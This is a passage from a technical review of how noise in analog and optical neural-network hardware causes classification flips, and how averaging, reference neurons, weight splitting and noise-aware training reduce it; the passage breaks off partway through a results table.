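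Margins of this size are plausible for the raw output sums. In a network of the same design, Maksimov and colleagues found output weights of typical size 1.2. If about ten hidden neurons are active and the weights are roughly independent, two output sums typically differ by about 5. The same weights amplify independent additive noise from the hidden layer about fivefold, which explains why additive noise does more harm in that layer.

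Semenova and Brunner also credit the softmax, the function that turns the output sums into probabilities. But the softmax never changes the order of the sums, so it can't remove noise that enters before it. If the noise entered after the softmax, the margin could be at most 1, and strong independent noise would flip many answers.

The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 therefore apply only to this network and task. On a task with many similar classes, the margins would be narrower and a network could fail at much lower noise.

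### Different answers to the same input

The noise in analog hardware changes with every run, so an input with a narrow margin can get the right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. If noise makes the answer wrong with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For outputs of 1.0 and 0.9 with 10% noise, two runs disagree 35% of the time, and the chance that ten runs all give the right answer is about 7%. For outputs of 1.0 and 0.5, two runs almost never disagree. A wrong answer caused by a chip's fixed errors repeats in every run on that chip, but another chip may give the right one.

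*Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) describes an extreme case, an optical system that recognizes images from very little light. Its detector registered fewer than one photon per light pattern on average, and 30 measurements of the same image gave very different readouts. Readouts from images of the same class still clustered together, so results from single runs can differ even when the system can distinguish the classes.

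Average accuracy doesn't show how often a network changes its answer for the same image. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly without noise. For 950 of them the outputs are 1.0 and 0.5, and for the other 50 they are 1.0 and 0.9. With 10% noise, each run gets about 11 images wrong, for an accuracy of 98.9%. Nearly all of these errors are among the 50 images with close outputs, each of which has a 23% chance of being misclassified in any run.

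Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, found a similar pattern on real hardware. Their chip adds up charge on capacitors, and each of its 16 neurons outputs 1 or 0 depending on which of two voltages is higher. They ran 4,078 small images of arrows through each of five chips ten times. Each chip's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.14 percentage points between runs, but only 90.3% of the images got the same answer as the software network in every run on every chip.

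Accuracy can stay stable while many answers change, because flips in opposite directions cancel. A standard deviation of 0.14 points is about 6 images, the same variation a chip would show if a coin toss decided its answers on 130 images in each run. The data do not show how many of the mismatches came from noise, since the 9.7% also includes fixed differences between the chips.

The mismatches occurred mostly where margins were small. The voltages inside the chips differed from their simulated values by about 18 millivolts on average. In 89% of the cases where a neuron produced a wrong bit, the predicted difference between the two voltages was below 30 millivolts. In the second layer, which gives the answer, most differences were above 100 millivolts.

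Average accuracy across chips can also hide a bad chip. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) warns that rare combinations of small device errors can cause large accuracy losses that ordinary averages over random trials miss.

### How many inputs are at risk

For a whole set of inputs, the flip rate depends mainly on how many margins lie close to zero. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a simple approximation for disturbances that are small compared with the spread of the margins:

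Flip rate ≈ (density of margins near zero) × (average size of the change in the margin) / 2

Suppose 4% of the inputs have margins between 0 and 0.1, which is a density of 0.4 per unit of margin. If the disturbance typically changes a margin by 0.05, then 2% of the inputs have margins small enough to flip. Half of the changes widen the margin, so about 1% of the answers flip. Felicio checked this factor of one half on language models disturbed by compression or by random noise on the weights, and found that the median share of changes that narrowed the margin was 50.4%.

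According to this formula, halving the noise halves the number of flips across a large set of inputs. For a single input with a wide margin, the flip rate falls much more. With outputs of 1.0 and 0.7, reducing the noise from 10% to 5% lowers the flip rate from 0.7% to less than one in a million.

A chip can treat a small measured margin between its two highest outputs as a sign that its answer may be wrong. *RACE-AIMC* simulates an analog classifier for small color pictures that answers only when this margin is large enough and otherwise passes the picture to a digital processor. The classifier answered 71% of the pictures and got 92.5% of those right, compared with 81% when it had to answer all of them. These figures imply that it would have classified about 53% of the rest correctly.

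But the digital processor got only about 55% of the same pictures right, so analog hardware did not cause most of those errors. The pictures with small margins were mainly ones that are difficult for this network on any hardware.

### When the output value itself matters

Many networks output a number instead of a class, such as a temperature forecast or a motor control signal, so they have no margin to absorb errors. An offset common to all outputs leaves a classifier's answer unchanged but shifts every forecast by the same amount, and a gain error of 5% turns a forecast of 20 degrees into 21. Semenova and Brunner also conclude that correlated noise matters less for classification than for networks that approximate a function.

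Some classifiers depend on the output values as well as their ranking. If a common gain error multiplied every output of the system in *RACE-AIMC* by 0.8, the ranking would not change, but every margin would shrink by a fifth, and the system would send more pictures to the digital processor.

### When one choice affects the next

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token and, in the simplest method, picks the one with the highest score. Each choice is a classification with its own margin, but the chosen token becomes part of the input for all later choices, so if noise changes one token, every token after it can change too.

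If each token flips with probability p, the chance that a text of L tokens contains at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^L. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) applies this formula to differences between graphics processors. A 200-token answer diverges in 18% of cases when p = 0.1% and in 55% when p = 0.4%.

Digital rounding errors alone can change a model's answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that 53.8% of a model's answers to school mathematics problems diverged when the processor handled a different number of prompts at once. Training the model to widen its small margins reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A divergent answer isn't necessarily wrong, since a model can reach the same result in other words.

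Such small errors can change the text because the two highest scores are sometimes exactly equal. In Felicio's models, this happened in about 1% of steps when the processor stored the scores in a common 16-bit format.

Analog errors are much larger. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the weighted sums of language models on a cluster of 16 flash memory chips and the remaining operations on digital hardware. Llama-3-8B, which writes from left to right, solved 74.8% of the school mathematics problems on digital hardware but only 51.2% with the analog chips. LLaDA-8B fell less, from 70.2% to 62.8%. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a masked text and fills it in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about.

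The difference between these two models could have other causes, such as their training. A more direct test varied only the round in which a small diffusion model had to commit to a token. Delaying this choice from round 0 to round 8 reduced the mismatch in the rest of the text from 0.835 to 0.265. By round 8 the model had more context, which widens the margins. The simulated weight errors were the same in every round, so averaging over changing noise cannot explain the improvement.

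## How can circuit design keep the signal above the noise?

Circuit designers can strengthen the signal, average several copies of it, or measure the noise that neurons share and remove it. Each method works against only some kinds of noise, so designers need to know which kind dominates in their device. Halving the noise by averaging takes four times as many copies.

| Kind of noise | What reduces it | What does not |
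|---|---|---|
| Additive, uncorrelated | Stronger signal, copies side by side, repeated runs | Subtracting a reference |
| Additive, correlated | Stronger signal, repeated runs, subtracting a reference | Copies side by side |
| Multiplicative, uncorrelated | Copies side by side, repeated runs | Stronger signal, subtracting a reference |
| Multiplicative, correlated | Repeated runs, dividing by a reference | Stronger signal, copies side by side, subtracting a reference |

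Copies are extra neurons or memory cells that receive the same input. A reference is an extra output that picks up the shared noise. Repeated runs help only against noise that changes between runs.

### A stronger signal

When the noise is additive, doubling the signal doubles the SNR. Designers can increase the signal by raising the input voltage or the brightness of the light, or by using larger conductances for the same weights. They can also rescale a layer's numbers to fill the range of the device. If a layer's outputs reach only 0.2 on a converter that accepts values up to 1, amplifying them fivefold before conversion makes the rounding error five times smaller relative to the signal.

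Multiplicative noise limits this method. How close a neuron gets to its SNR ceiling depends on how far its output lies above the crossover output, where the two kinds of noise are equally strong:

| Output, relative to the crossover | Share of the SNR ceiling | Power, relative to the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 71% | 1 |
| 2 | 89% | 4 |
| 3 | 95% | 9 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 100 |

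The power column applies to a memory array whose input voltage is raised. Doubling the voltage also doubles the current, so the power quadruples. Raising the signal from the crossover to three times the crossover takes nine times the power and increases the SNR by a third. Raising it from three to ten times the crossover multiplies the power by another eleven and adds only 5% to the SNR. Beyond two or three times the crossover, designers gain more by reducing the multiplicative noise than by raising the signal further.

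### An experiment with amplifier settings

Kern (2023), in *Optimized Calibration for Analog Computations Targeting Deep Neural Networks*, studied how much the settings of the BrainScaleS-2 chip matter. The chip, from Heidelberg University, imitates biological neurons but can also multiply matrices. Each input sends a current pulse onto a wire. The input sets the pulse's length and the weight sets its strength. The pulse raises the wire's voltage, which then decays. An amplifier turns this voltage into a current that charges a capacitor. The capacitor's charge gives the weighted sum, which the ADC converts to an 8-bit number.

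With all weights at zero, the output still had a standard deviation of about 1.1 steps. Kern expected this noise floor to grow with the square root of the measurement time, as the sum of many independent disturbances would, but it grew linearly, as roughly 1 + 0.0009·t. Here t is the product of the number of inputs, the number of times the chip sends each one, and the number of waiting cycles after each pulse. A small offset current that stays constant during a run but differs between runs could explain the linear growth.

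The line shows what a chip gains by sending every input several times within one run. With 64 inputs and 5 waiting cycles, sending them four times makes the signal four times as strong, while the noise floor rises from 1.3 to 2.2 steps. This raises the SNR of a weak signal by a factor of about 2.4. No number of repeats could raise it by more than a factor of 4.5, because noise and signal eventually grow at the same rate. Sending the inputs four times roughly doubles the running time, and the energy would double as well if the chip's power is nearly constant, as Kern assumes.

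Kern then lowered the amplifier's gain to about a third of the default. The noise floor fell, but outputs could no longer rise above about 70. To restore the range, Kern made the voltage on the wire decay more slowly, so that each pulse charged the capacitor for longer. With both changes, the noise was lower than with the default settings for outputs up to about 70, similar above that, and slightly higher at around 110. Small outputs are more common in neural networks, so this is a good trade, although the slower decay makes it easier for pulses to pile up and saturate the circuit.

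Kern tested the settings on a three-layer network that recognizes spoken commands. The network first trained in software, where it reached 84.8% accuracy, and then continued training on the chip:

| Chip settings | Accuracy before training on the chip | Accuracy after training on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 17.2% | 68.4% |
| Better repeat and waiting settings | 44.9% | 74.5% |
| Also lower gain and slower decay | 57.9% | 75.6% |

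The timing settings accounted for 6 of the 7 points gained after training on the chip. The new amplifier settings added 13 points before that training but only 1 point after it. That 1 point is hard to distinguish from chance, since validation accuracy typically varied by several tenths of a point between the last rounds of training.

The scale of the numbers mattered more. When Kern kept adjusting the scale to the largest value at the time, the best accuracy with these settings was 73.2%. With a fixed scale, the network learned larger weights, which produced stronger signals, and it reached the 75.6% shown in the table. Even then, the second and third layers used only a small part of the output range. They have 128 inputs each, compared with 1,024 in the first layer, and a single amplifier setting can't suit both sizes. Changing that setting between layers would take too long, so Kern suggests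 adjusting the number of repeats for each layer.

### Averaging copies

Suppose m neurons receive the same input and have independent errors, each with variance v. The sum of the errors has variance m·v. Averaging divides the sum by m and its variance by m², which leaves v/m. The SNR therefore rises by a factor of √m. This applies to both additive and multiplicative noise, so averaging can raise the SNR above the ceiling of a single neuron.

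With D_M = 10⁻³, the SNR of a single neuron cannot exceed 22.4. An SNR of 100 requires a relative noise variance of 1/10,000. A single neuron has 2D_M = 20/10,000, so reaching that SNR takes 20 copies of the neuron. With additive noise of D_A = 10⁻⁴ as well, it takes 22 copies at an output of 1.

Each additional bit of precision requires halving the error, which takes four times as many copies and about four times the energy. Going from 4 to 7 bits therefore takes 64 times as many copies. The size of a digital multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the same increase makes it only about three times as large. This makes analog hardware most attractive at low precision.

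Averaging over side-by-side copies takes up chip area, while averaging over repeated runs takes time, and the two methods reduce different errors. When a chip writes a weight into several cells, their separate programming errors partly cancel in the average. Reading a single cell many times doesn't reduce its programming error or any noise too slow to change between reads. Repeated runs do average out the flicker of a lamp, which side-by-side copies can't do because the flicker affects all the neurons at once. If correlated and uncorrelated additive noise are equally strong, even an unlimited number of side-by-side copies raises the SNR by only 41%.

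The copies also reduce the converter's relative error, especially if the chip combines them before conversion. If four cells feed the same column wire, their currents add before they reach the converter. The signal is then four times as large while the converter's error stays the same, so the relative error falls to a quarter, provided the converter can handle the larger sum. If the chip converts each copy separately and averages the results, the relative error falls only by half, and the chip needs four conversions instead of one.

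Averaging after the activation function can also leave a systematic error. A sigmoid turns a sum of 2 into 0.88. If noise with a standard deviation of 2 enters before the sigmoid, the average output is about 0.78, because the curve flattens toward 1, so upward errors change the output less than downward ones. Averaging more copies brings the result closer to 0.78 rather than the correct 0.88. Averaging the sums before the sigmoid avoids this problem.

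Semenova and Brunner tested averaging in 2024 on their digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons. They copied each hidden neuron up to 20 times and divided its outgoing weights by the number of copies, without retraining the network. With 10 copies, the network kept its accuracy under uncorrelated noise of either kind up to a √(2D) of 0.5. The original network began to lose accuracy at about 0.2 for additive noise. By the √m rule, 10 copies should raise that threshold to about 0.6.

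In the simulation, ten copies of each hidden neuron also meant ten times as many weights, or 158,800 instead of 15,880. Real hardware may need fewer. If the noise arises in the neuron itself, a circuit can compute the weighted sum once and feed it to ten neurons. If it arises in the memory cells, they need copying too.

Maksimov and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time and used three copies of each neuron in that layer. Accuracy improved in every case, but least when the noise was in an early layer and entered after the activation function. They write that m copies reduce the noise variance by a factor of m², citing the 2022 paper by Semenova and Brunner. That paper derives a factor of m, so three copies reduce the variance to a third rather than a ninth.

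They also recommend copying the neurons in all later layers, even those without noise. This can't help in their model, because copies of a noiseless neuron that receive the same noisy input all give the same wrong output, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error. In real hardware every layer has some noise, so copies in later layers are useful, but only against the noise from those layers.

### Averaging or voting

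A classifier can also run the whole network several times on the same input. It can average the outputs and then pick the highest, or it can let each run pick a class and take the majority. For outputs of 1.0 and 0.9 with 10% noise, the error rates are:

| Runs | Averaging the outputs | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 5% | 8% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 3.4% |

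Voting is less efficient than averaging because it counts a narrow win the same as a clear one, so it needs seven runs to match what averaging achieves with five. It is still useful when the hardware reports only the winning class, and it prevents a single extreme output from distorting the result.

Running every input five times takes five times the energy, but most inputs don't need it. Of the 1,000 images in the previous section, 950 have outputs of 1.0 and 0.5, and 50 have outputs of 1.0 and 0.9. A single run misclassifies about 11 of the 1,000. If the chip reruns an image only when its two outputs differ by less than 0.25, and then classifies it by the average of five new runs, it reruns about 55 images and the total number of runs rises by 28%. The expected number of errors falls to about 2, the same as if the chip had run every image five times.

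### Counting one-bit comparisons

The averaging can also happen in the readout. In *NOVA-CIM*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose replacing a memory array's ADC with a simple comparator. In every cycle, the comparator checks whether the column current exceeds a random reference drawn uniformly between zero and the largest possible current. A current at 30% of the maximum exceeds the reference in 30% of cycles on average, so a counter can estimate the current by counting those cycles.

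Counting a comparator's outputs over N cycles averages out read noise that changes in every cycle, so the variance of that noise falls as 1/N. Programming error stays the same in every cycle, so counting doesn't reduce it. An 8.5-bit ADC made with the same process takes up 2.84 times as much area as the comparator and its amplifier, but the comparator readout takes N cycles.

Ren and colleagues simulated an image classifier and report 84.48% accuracy with read noise, compared with 84.51% for the digital version. With a conventional ADC, accuracy leveled off at about 80.3% no matter how precise the converter was. But the simulation used the expected value of the count, as if N were infinite, so it left out the randomness of the comparisons.

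That randomness is larger than the noise the method is meant to remove. For a current in the middle of the range, each comparison is like a coin toss, and the estimate after N comparisons has a variance of 0.25/N. With 4,096 comparisons, the longest stream that Ren and colleagues tested, the standard deviation is 0.8% of the full range, whereas the read noise in their test was 0.2%. The counter would need 62,500 comparisons to match a single reading with a precise ADC. The design saves area, but the results don't show that it is more accurate at any practical speed. A conventional ADC would also approach the noise-free accuracy if it averaged enough readings.

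### Splitting a weight into digits

A memory cell can store only a few levels, so precise weights need several cells. These cells can hold identical copies or the digits of a weight. Suppose a cell holds whole numbers from −7 to 7. Two cells can then represent b·H + L, where H is the high digit, L is the low digit and b is the base. In base 5, the number 38 becomes H = 7 and L = 3. The chip multiplies the input by each digit, multiplies the high result by 5 and adds the low one.

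A larger base b gives finer steps but multiplies the noise of the high digit by b. With base 1, the two cells share the weight equally, which averages the noise but adds little resolution. Engineers often use base 16, with four bits in each cell.

Aktukmak and Roberts (2026), in *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix–Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators*, derive the best compromise. Let η be the standard deviation of the noise in one reading, divided by the typical size of the signal. They assume that this noise is additive. The noise contributes an error proportional to η²·(1 + b²)/(1 + b)², and rounding contributes one proportional to 1/(12·7²·(1 + b)²). The sum is smallest at:

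b = 1 + 1/(12·7²·η²)

For η = 0.02 the best base is 5.25, which means 5 in practice. For η = 0.1 it is 1.17, so with strong noise equal copies are best. For η = 0.02, their formula gives these errors, as shares of the mean square of the correct output:

| Base | Error from noise | Error from rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.38% | 0.56% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 0.30% |
| 16 | 0.32% | 0.01% | 0.33% |

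They also simulated an array of 512 by 512 cells with programming error, voltage loss along the wires and ADC rounding. Base 5 was best there too, beating equal copies by 1.6 decibels and base 16 by 3.3 decibels. Their SNR compares the mean squares of signal and error, so the mean squared error with base 16 was 2.1 times as large as with base 5. Using identical copies of the whole array to gain 3.3 decibels would take about twice the hardware, whereas changing the base takes no extra cells or readings.

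Noise accounts for only 0.3 decibels of the advantage over base 16, according to the table. The formula holds only if the low cell can store every remainder, which it can't above base 8. In base 16, these cells can't represent the number 8, because the low digit would have to be 8 or −8. Errors of this kind probably account for most of the 3.3-decibel advantage.

Aktukmak and Roberts present the formula as a way to find the best base from one noise measurement. Their simulation doesn't test the formula independently, because they inferred η ≈ 0.02 from the base that turned out best. The exact base matters little, since in the formula, bases 3 to 8 all come within 0.2 decibels of the optimum. With three or four cells per weight, the best base for the same noise falls to 2.

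The rule also depends on the kind of noise. If each cell's noise is proportional to its contents, the high digit of a large weight carries nearly all of the signal and the noise, so splitting the weight into digits averages out almost none of the noise. Two equal copies still halve the variance. In a device with both kinds of noise, the best base lies between 1 and the value from the formula.

### Subtracting shared noise with a ghost neuron

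Copies of a neuron don't help when all the neurons in a layer have the same error, but the circuit can then measure that error. In 2022, Semenova and Brunner proposed adding a ghost neuron, which receives no input, to the layer. Its output contains only noise, and the circuit subtracts it from the outputs of the other neurons.

Let a be the additive error that all neurons share, with variance 2D_C, and let each neuron also have its own additive error with variance 2D_A. A neuron with signal x then outputs x + a + e, and the ghost neuron outputs a + e_g. Subtracting one from the other gives:

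(x + a + e) − (a + e_g) = x + e − e_g

Subtraction cancels the shared error. The two remaining errors are independent, so their variances add to 4D_A, twice the uncorrelated variance before subtraction. Subtracting therefore reduces the total variance only if D_C is larger than D_A. With D_C = 10⁻³ and D_A = 10⁻⁴, the values in the 2022 paper, the variance falls from 0.0022 to 0.0004.

Subtracting a ghost neuron doubles the variance and also puts the same e_g in every neuron in the layer. Half of the remaining variance is therefore correlated, and later layers can't average it out. A designer can reduce it by subtracting the mean of several ghost neurons instead. Ten of them would lower the variance from 4D_A to 2.2D_A, and this would take ten neurons per layer rather than ten copies of every neuron.

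In a real network, a shared error shifts each neuron in the next layer in proportion to the sum of that neuron's incoming weights. The ghost neuron therefore needs a separate weight for each neuron in the next layer, equal to minus the sum of that neuron's other incoming weights. The ghost weight is −3 if the others add up to 3, and −1 only if they add up to 1.

Large weight sums make the ghost neuron's own noise a serious problem. In one of Kolesnikov and Semenova's convolutional networks, the weights into one output add up to about 659 in magnitude. A single ghost neuron would replace a shared error multiplied by 659 with its own error multiplied by 659. This would still help if the shared noise is much stronger than the ghost neuron's, but making the output quiet would take many ghost neurons.

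### Ghost neurons in trained classifiers

Semenova and Brunner tried the method in 2022 on a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons. Its accuracy was 97.54% without noise and 92.97% with additive noise at the intensities above. They then made four copies of each neuron and gave the last layer a ghost neuron with a weight of −1. The highest SNR at the output rose from 25 to 100, but accuracy rose only to 93.1%.

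Adding ghost neurons to every layer and setting each ghost weight to minus the sum of the other weights gave an accuracy of 97.49%. The SNR stayed in the same range as before. The likely reason is that an offset shared by all outputs doesn't change which one is highest, so removing it from the last layer improves the SNR but not the accuracy. The offsets in earlier layers do change the ranking, and only the matched ghost weights removed them.

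The fall to 92.97% is surprising, since the smaller network in their 2024 study lost almost no accuracy with noise more than four times as large. That study added noise to one layer at a time, whereas the earlier simulation seems to have had noise throughout the network. If this included the input layer, an offset shared by all 784 pixels would have reached each hidden neuron multiplied by the sum of that neuron's 784 weights.

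The 2024 study compared three versions of the ghost neuron, with correlated additive noise in the hidden layer. Using a weight of −1 for every output didn't reduce the effect of the noise. With the matched weights, accuracy no longer depended on the noise, but it was lower than the original network's accuracy at low noise. Accuracy fell because a sigmoid turns an input of zero into 0.5, so the ghost neuron also sent a constant signal. With a weight of −3, this signal shifted the next neuron's sum by −1.5.

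In the third version, Semenova and Brunner gave the ghost neuron a large negative input, which brought its output close to zero. The network then kept its noise-free accuracy at every noise level they tested. Neurons with a ReLU or a hyperbolic tangent don't need this correction, because they already output zero for an input of zero. To find the right ghost weights on a chip, a circuit can set all the neurons of a layer to 1 and measure the resulting sums of the weights.

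These simulations assume that the ghost neuron picks up exactly the same shared noise as its neighbors, but on a real chip the match will be imperfect. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.9, subtraction leaves 20% of the shared variance, and at 0.5 it removes none. The noise must also enter after the activation function. If the noise enters before, the large negative input keeps the ghost neuron on the flat part of the sigmoid, where it hardly responds to noise. Each of the other neurons would scale the shared error by the slope at its own sum, so the circuit would have to subtract the reference before the activation function.

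### Removing shared gain errors

Subtracting the same number from every output can't remove correlated multiplicative noise, because the error is proportional to each output. If the light source of an optical network is briefly 5% too bright, an output of 1.0 becomes 1.05 and an output of 0.2 becomes 0.21, so the errors are 0.05 and 0.01. A ghost neuron can't measure this noise, because its signal is zero and stays zero when the light gets 5% brighter.

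Dividing by the output of a reference neuron removes a shared gain error, provided the reference's correct output is known and isn't zero. In this example, a reference neuron that should output 1.0 outputs 1.05, and dividing the other outputs by 1.05 restores them to 1.0 and 0.2. The reference neuron's own noise then adds a new gain error shared by every output. With D_A = 10⁻⁴, additive noise causes a 1.4% error in a reference output of 1, so division would replace the 4.5% shared gain error for D_M = 10⁻³ with one of 1.4%. A reference three times as strong would reduce the new error to 0.5%.

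To correct for a flickering lamp, the chip has to measure the reference at the same moment as the other outputs. For slow changes such as drift, an occasional measurement is enough.

When a chip stores a weight as the difference between two memory cells, subtraction cancels any offset that both cells share. It doesn't cancel a shared gain error, although Aktukmak and Roberts suggest that it does. If both conductances are 5% too high, so is their difference, and the result needs rescaling. In the last layer of a classifier, a designer may not have to correct a shared gain error, because it doesn't change which output is highest.

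### Which layers deserve extra hardware

Semenova and Brunner advised designers in 2022 to devote more resources to the input and output layers. In the linear network from 2019, this would take few extra neurons, because nearly all the uncorrelated noise at the output came from the single input neuron and the single output neuron. Using ten copies of each would add 18 neurons to the network's 402 and raise the SNR by a factor of 3.1. Using ten copies of every neuron would raise it by a factor of 3.2 but require 4,020 neurons.

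In the trained digit classifiers from the previous two sections, by contrast, noise after the activation function did the most harm in the early hidden layers. So extra hardware belongs at the ends of a network that outputs a number, such as a forecast, and in the early hidden layers of a classifier like these. For any other network, a designer can find the sensitive layers by simulating noise in one layer at a time.

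### Weights that reduce noise

The choice of weights can reduce uncorrelated noise without extra hardware. Semenova and Brunner compared two sets of 100 weights. Each set summed to about 1, so both left the variance of correlated additive noise almost unchanged. The first set multiplied the variance of uncorrelated noise by 0.14 and the second by 3.4. The second did worse because it contained large weights of opposite signs.

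They recommend training networks toward weights for which Nμ² is larger than η, where N is the number of inputs, μ the mean weight and η the mean squared weight. Their abstract omits N and so requires μ² to be larger than η, which is impossible for any set of weights. Meeting the correct condition only means that uncorrelated noise does less harm than correlated noise of the same intensity. The last weight matrix in the widest network of Maksimov and colleagues meets it, but still multiplies the variance of uncorrelated noise by 6.8 and that of correlated noise by about 12.

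A better target is a small Nη relative to the signal the weights let through. This has a limit, because uncorrelated noise averages out best when all the weights are equal, and a neuron with equal weights only computes the mean of its inputs. It can't distinguish a 3 from an 8 if both images have the same number of dark pixels. Ordinary training doesn't favor small values of Nη either. Maksimov and colleagues varied the depth and width of their networks but never got a value below 1, and they report that the weight statistics shifted the other way only when noise was present during training.

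## What does a network gain from being trained with noise?

A network trained with simulated noise learns weights that still give the right answers when the hardware is noisy. In simulations, this recovers much of the accuracy lost to noise without extra circuits. The gain is large for additive noise, because the network can strengthen its signal, but smaller when every layer has multiplicative noise, because a stronger signal doesn't raise the maximum signal-to-noise ratio.

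### How the method works

Ordinary training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the network computes its outputs for some training examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far those outputs are from the correct answers. In the backward pass, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

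Noise-aware training changes only the forward pass. The computer adds random errors to the weights or to the neurons' outputs, about as large as those expected on the chip, and draws new ones on each pass. It calculates the gradients as usual and applies them to the clean weights. After training, the clean weights go onto the chip, which adds its own noise.

The random errors change what training minimizes. For a weight w with noise of standard deviation σ, the average loss is approximately:

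L(w) + ½·σ²·L″(w)

L″ is the curvature of the loss, which is high in a narrow valley and low in a wide one. Suppose a narrow valley has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 200, and a wide one has a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 10. The narrow valley is better without noise, but with σ = 0.05 the average loss rises to 0.35 in the narrow valley and 0.13 in the wide one, so noise-aware training favors the wide valley.

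### From 1994 to hardware-aware training

Murray and Edwards showed in 1994 that adding noise to the weights during training makes small networks more tolerant of weight errors. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020) cites that work and applies the method to a much larger network, the image classifier ResNet-32, with 361,722 weights. The researchers first trained it without noise, then continued with weight errors whose standard deviation was 3.8% of the largest weight in each layer, a figure based on measurements of their devices. They wrote each weight into two phase-change devices, read the conductances back and did the remaining calculations in software. The network classified 93.75% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 93.87% for the noise-free software version.

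The simulated noise did not have to match the device closely. Joshi and colleagues also tried adding noise to the layer inputs, to the weighted sums, or to the training images alone, and could tune each method to a similar accuracy. Adding noise to the weights preserved accuracy best as the devices aged.

Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Machines*, added a teacher, which is a noise-free copy of the network. The noisy network learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all the classes, as well as the correct answers. Engineers call this distillation. With the larger classifier ResNet-50 and the thousand classes of the ImageNet picture collection, simulated weight noise had these effects on accuracy:

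| Noise, relative to the range of the weights | No retraining | Training with noise | Noise and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| 2% | 73.0% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| 4% | 64.4% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| 6% | 46.3% | 65.3% | 67.5% |

The range runs from the most negative to the most positive weight, so 2% of it is 4% of the largest weight, close to the level that Joshi and colleagues used. At that noise level, training with noise raises accuracy by only half a point. At three times that level, it raises accuracy by 19 points, but the network remains almost 10 points below its noise-free accuracy.

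In 2023 Rasch and colleagues extended the method, which they call hardware-aware training, to 11 networks and to many more hardware errors, including drift, converter limits and voltage loss along the wires. They scored the networks on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for the digital version. One hour after simulated programming, the training raised the score of the image classifier DenseNet-121 from 70.7 to 96.4 and that of a speech recognizer from 81.4 to 99.4. Five networks came within one point of their digital versions. Most of the other six were image classifiers, which lost up to 3.6 points.

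### One kind of noise at a time

*Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025) shows which kinds of noise a network can learn to tolerate. Kolesnikov and Semenova trained digit classifiers with 20 sigmoid neurons in the hidden layer, adding noise of intensity D = 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 to that layer's outputs. They then tested each network at many noise levels.

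Uncorrelated noise at D = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.45, almost half the range of a sigmoid. Accuracy during training with this noise was noticeably lower than without noise, mostly because the noise was active at the time. When Kolesnikov and Semenova switched it off, the network matched the one trained without noise, at close to 90%. With the noise on, it was the more accurate of the two.

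Training with too much noise did damage that remained after the noise was reduced. At D = 0.5, the network trained with additive noise reached only about 35% accuracy, and about 60% after the noise was reduced. With multiplicative noise, the figures were 65% and 80%. Maksimov and colleagues report the same pattern for pictures of clothing and for CIFAR-10 in a later version of the study.

Training helped most against correlated additive noise. The trained networks became almost immune to it, even at higher intensities than they had trained with. This is probably because training made the weights into each of the ten outputs add up to the same total, so an offset shared by all the neurons that feed the outputs can't change the outputs' ranking. Equal totals impose only nine conditions on the 200 weights, so the network can meet them and still fit the data.

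Training with correlated multiplicative noise had almost no effect. This noise multiplies all the outputs by the same gain, so it changes the answer only when the gain is negative and reverses their ranking. Changing the weights cannot easily correct that reversal.

The study also covered echo-state networks, with 1,000 reservoir neurons, that predicted a chaotic time series. Here training adjusts only the output weights w_j, so the rules for sums from the second section show what it can achieve. Leaving aside noise that circulates in the reservoir, the average squared error for a target u is:

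(Σ w_j·x_j − u)² + variance of the noise in the sum

For uncorrelated additive noise, the second term is 2D_A·Σ w_j². Training with noise therefore penalizes large weights, such as the output weights of almost a billion in Semenova's linear networks. For correlated additive noise, the term is 2D_A·(Σ w_j)², which training can reduce by letting positive and negative weights cancel. For correlated multiplicative noise, the term is 2D_M times the square of the output, which training can't make small without making the prediction wrong.

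The results fit these formulas. When the network received the correct series as input, training with noise lowered the error for every kind of noise except correlated multiplicative noise, where it made no difference. When the network used its own predictions as input, training with noise clearly helped only against uncorrelated additive noise, raising the intensity at which the signal was lost from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². For the other three kinds, the signal was lost at the same intensity with or without noise in training.

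### The Walking Noise experiments

Borras and colleagues ran more than 490,000 experiments with ReLU networks on five tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 pictures and spoken commands. They added noise to one layer at a time, as described earlier, and also to all layers at once.

They again measured tolerance by the midpoint noise level, the standard deviation σ at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to random guessing. For a ten-class classifier with a best accuracy of 75%, the halfway accuracy is 42.5%. They found the midpoint noise level by fitting an S-shaped curve to the accuracies at many noise levels. In this table, noise enters every layer, and the networks use batch normalization. The simple network has three fully connected layers, and LeNet-5 and CNN-S are small convolutional networks.

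| Task and network | Additive, noise only in use | Additive, also in training | Multiplicative, noise only in use | Multiplicative, also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple | 0.35 | 1.57 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
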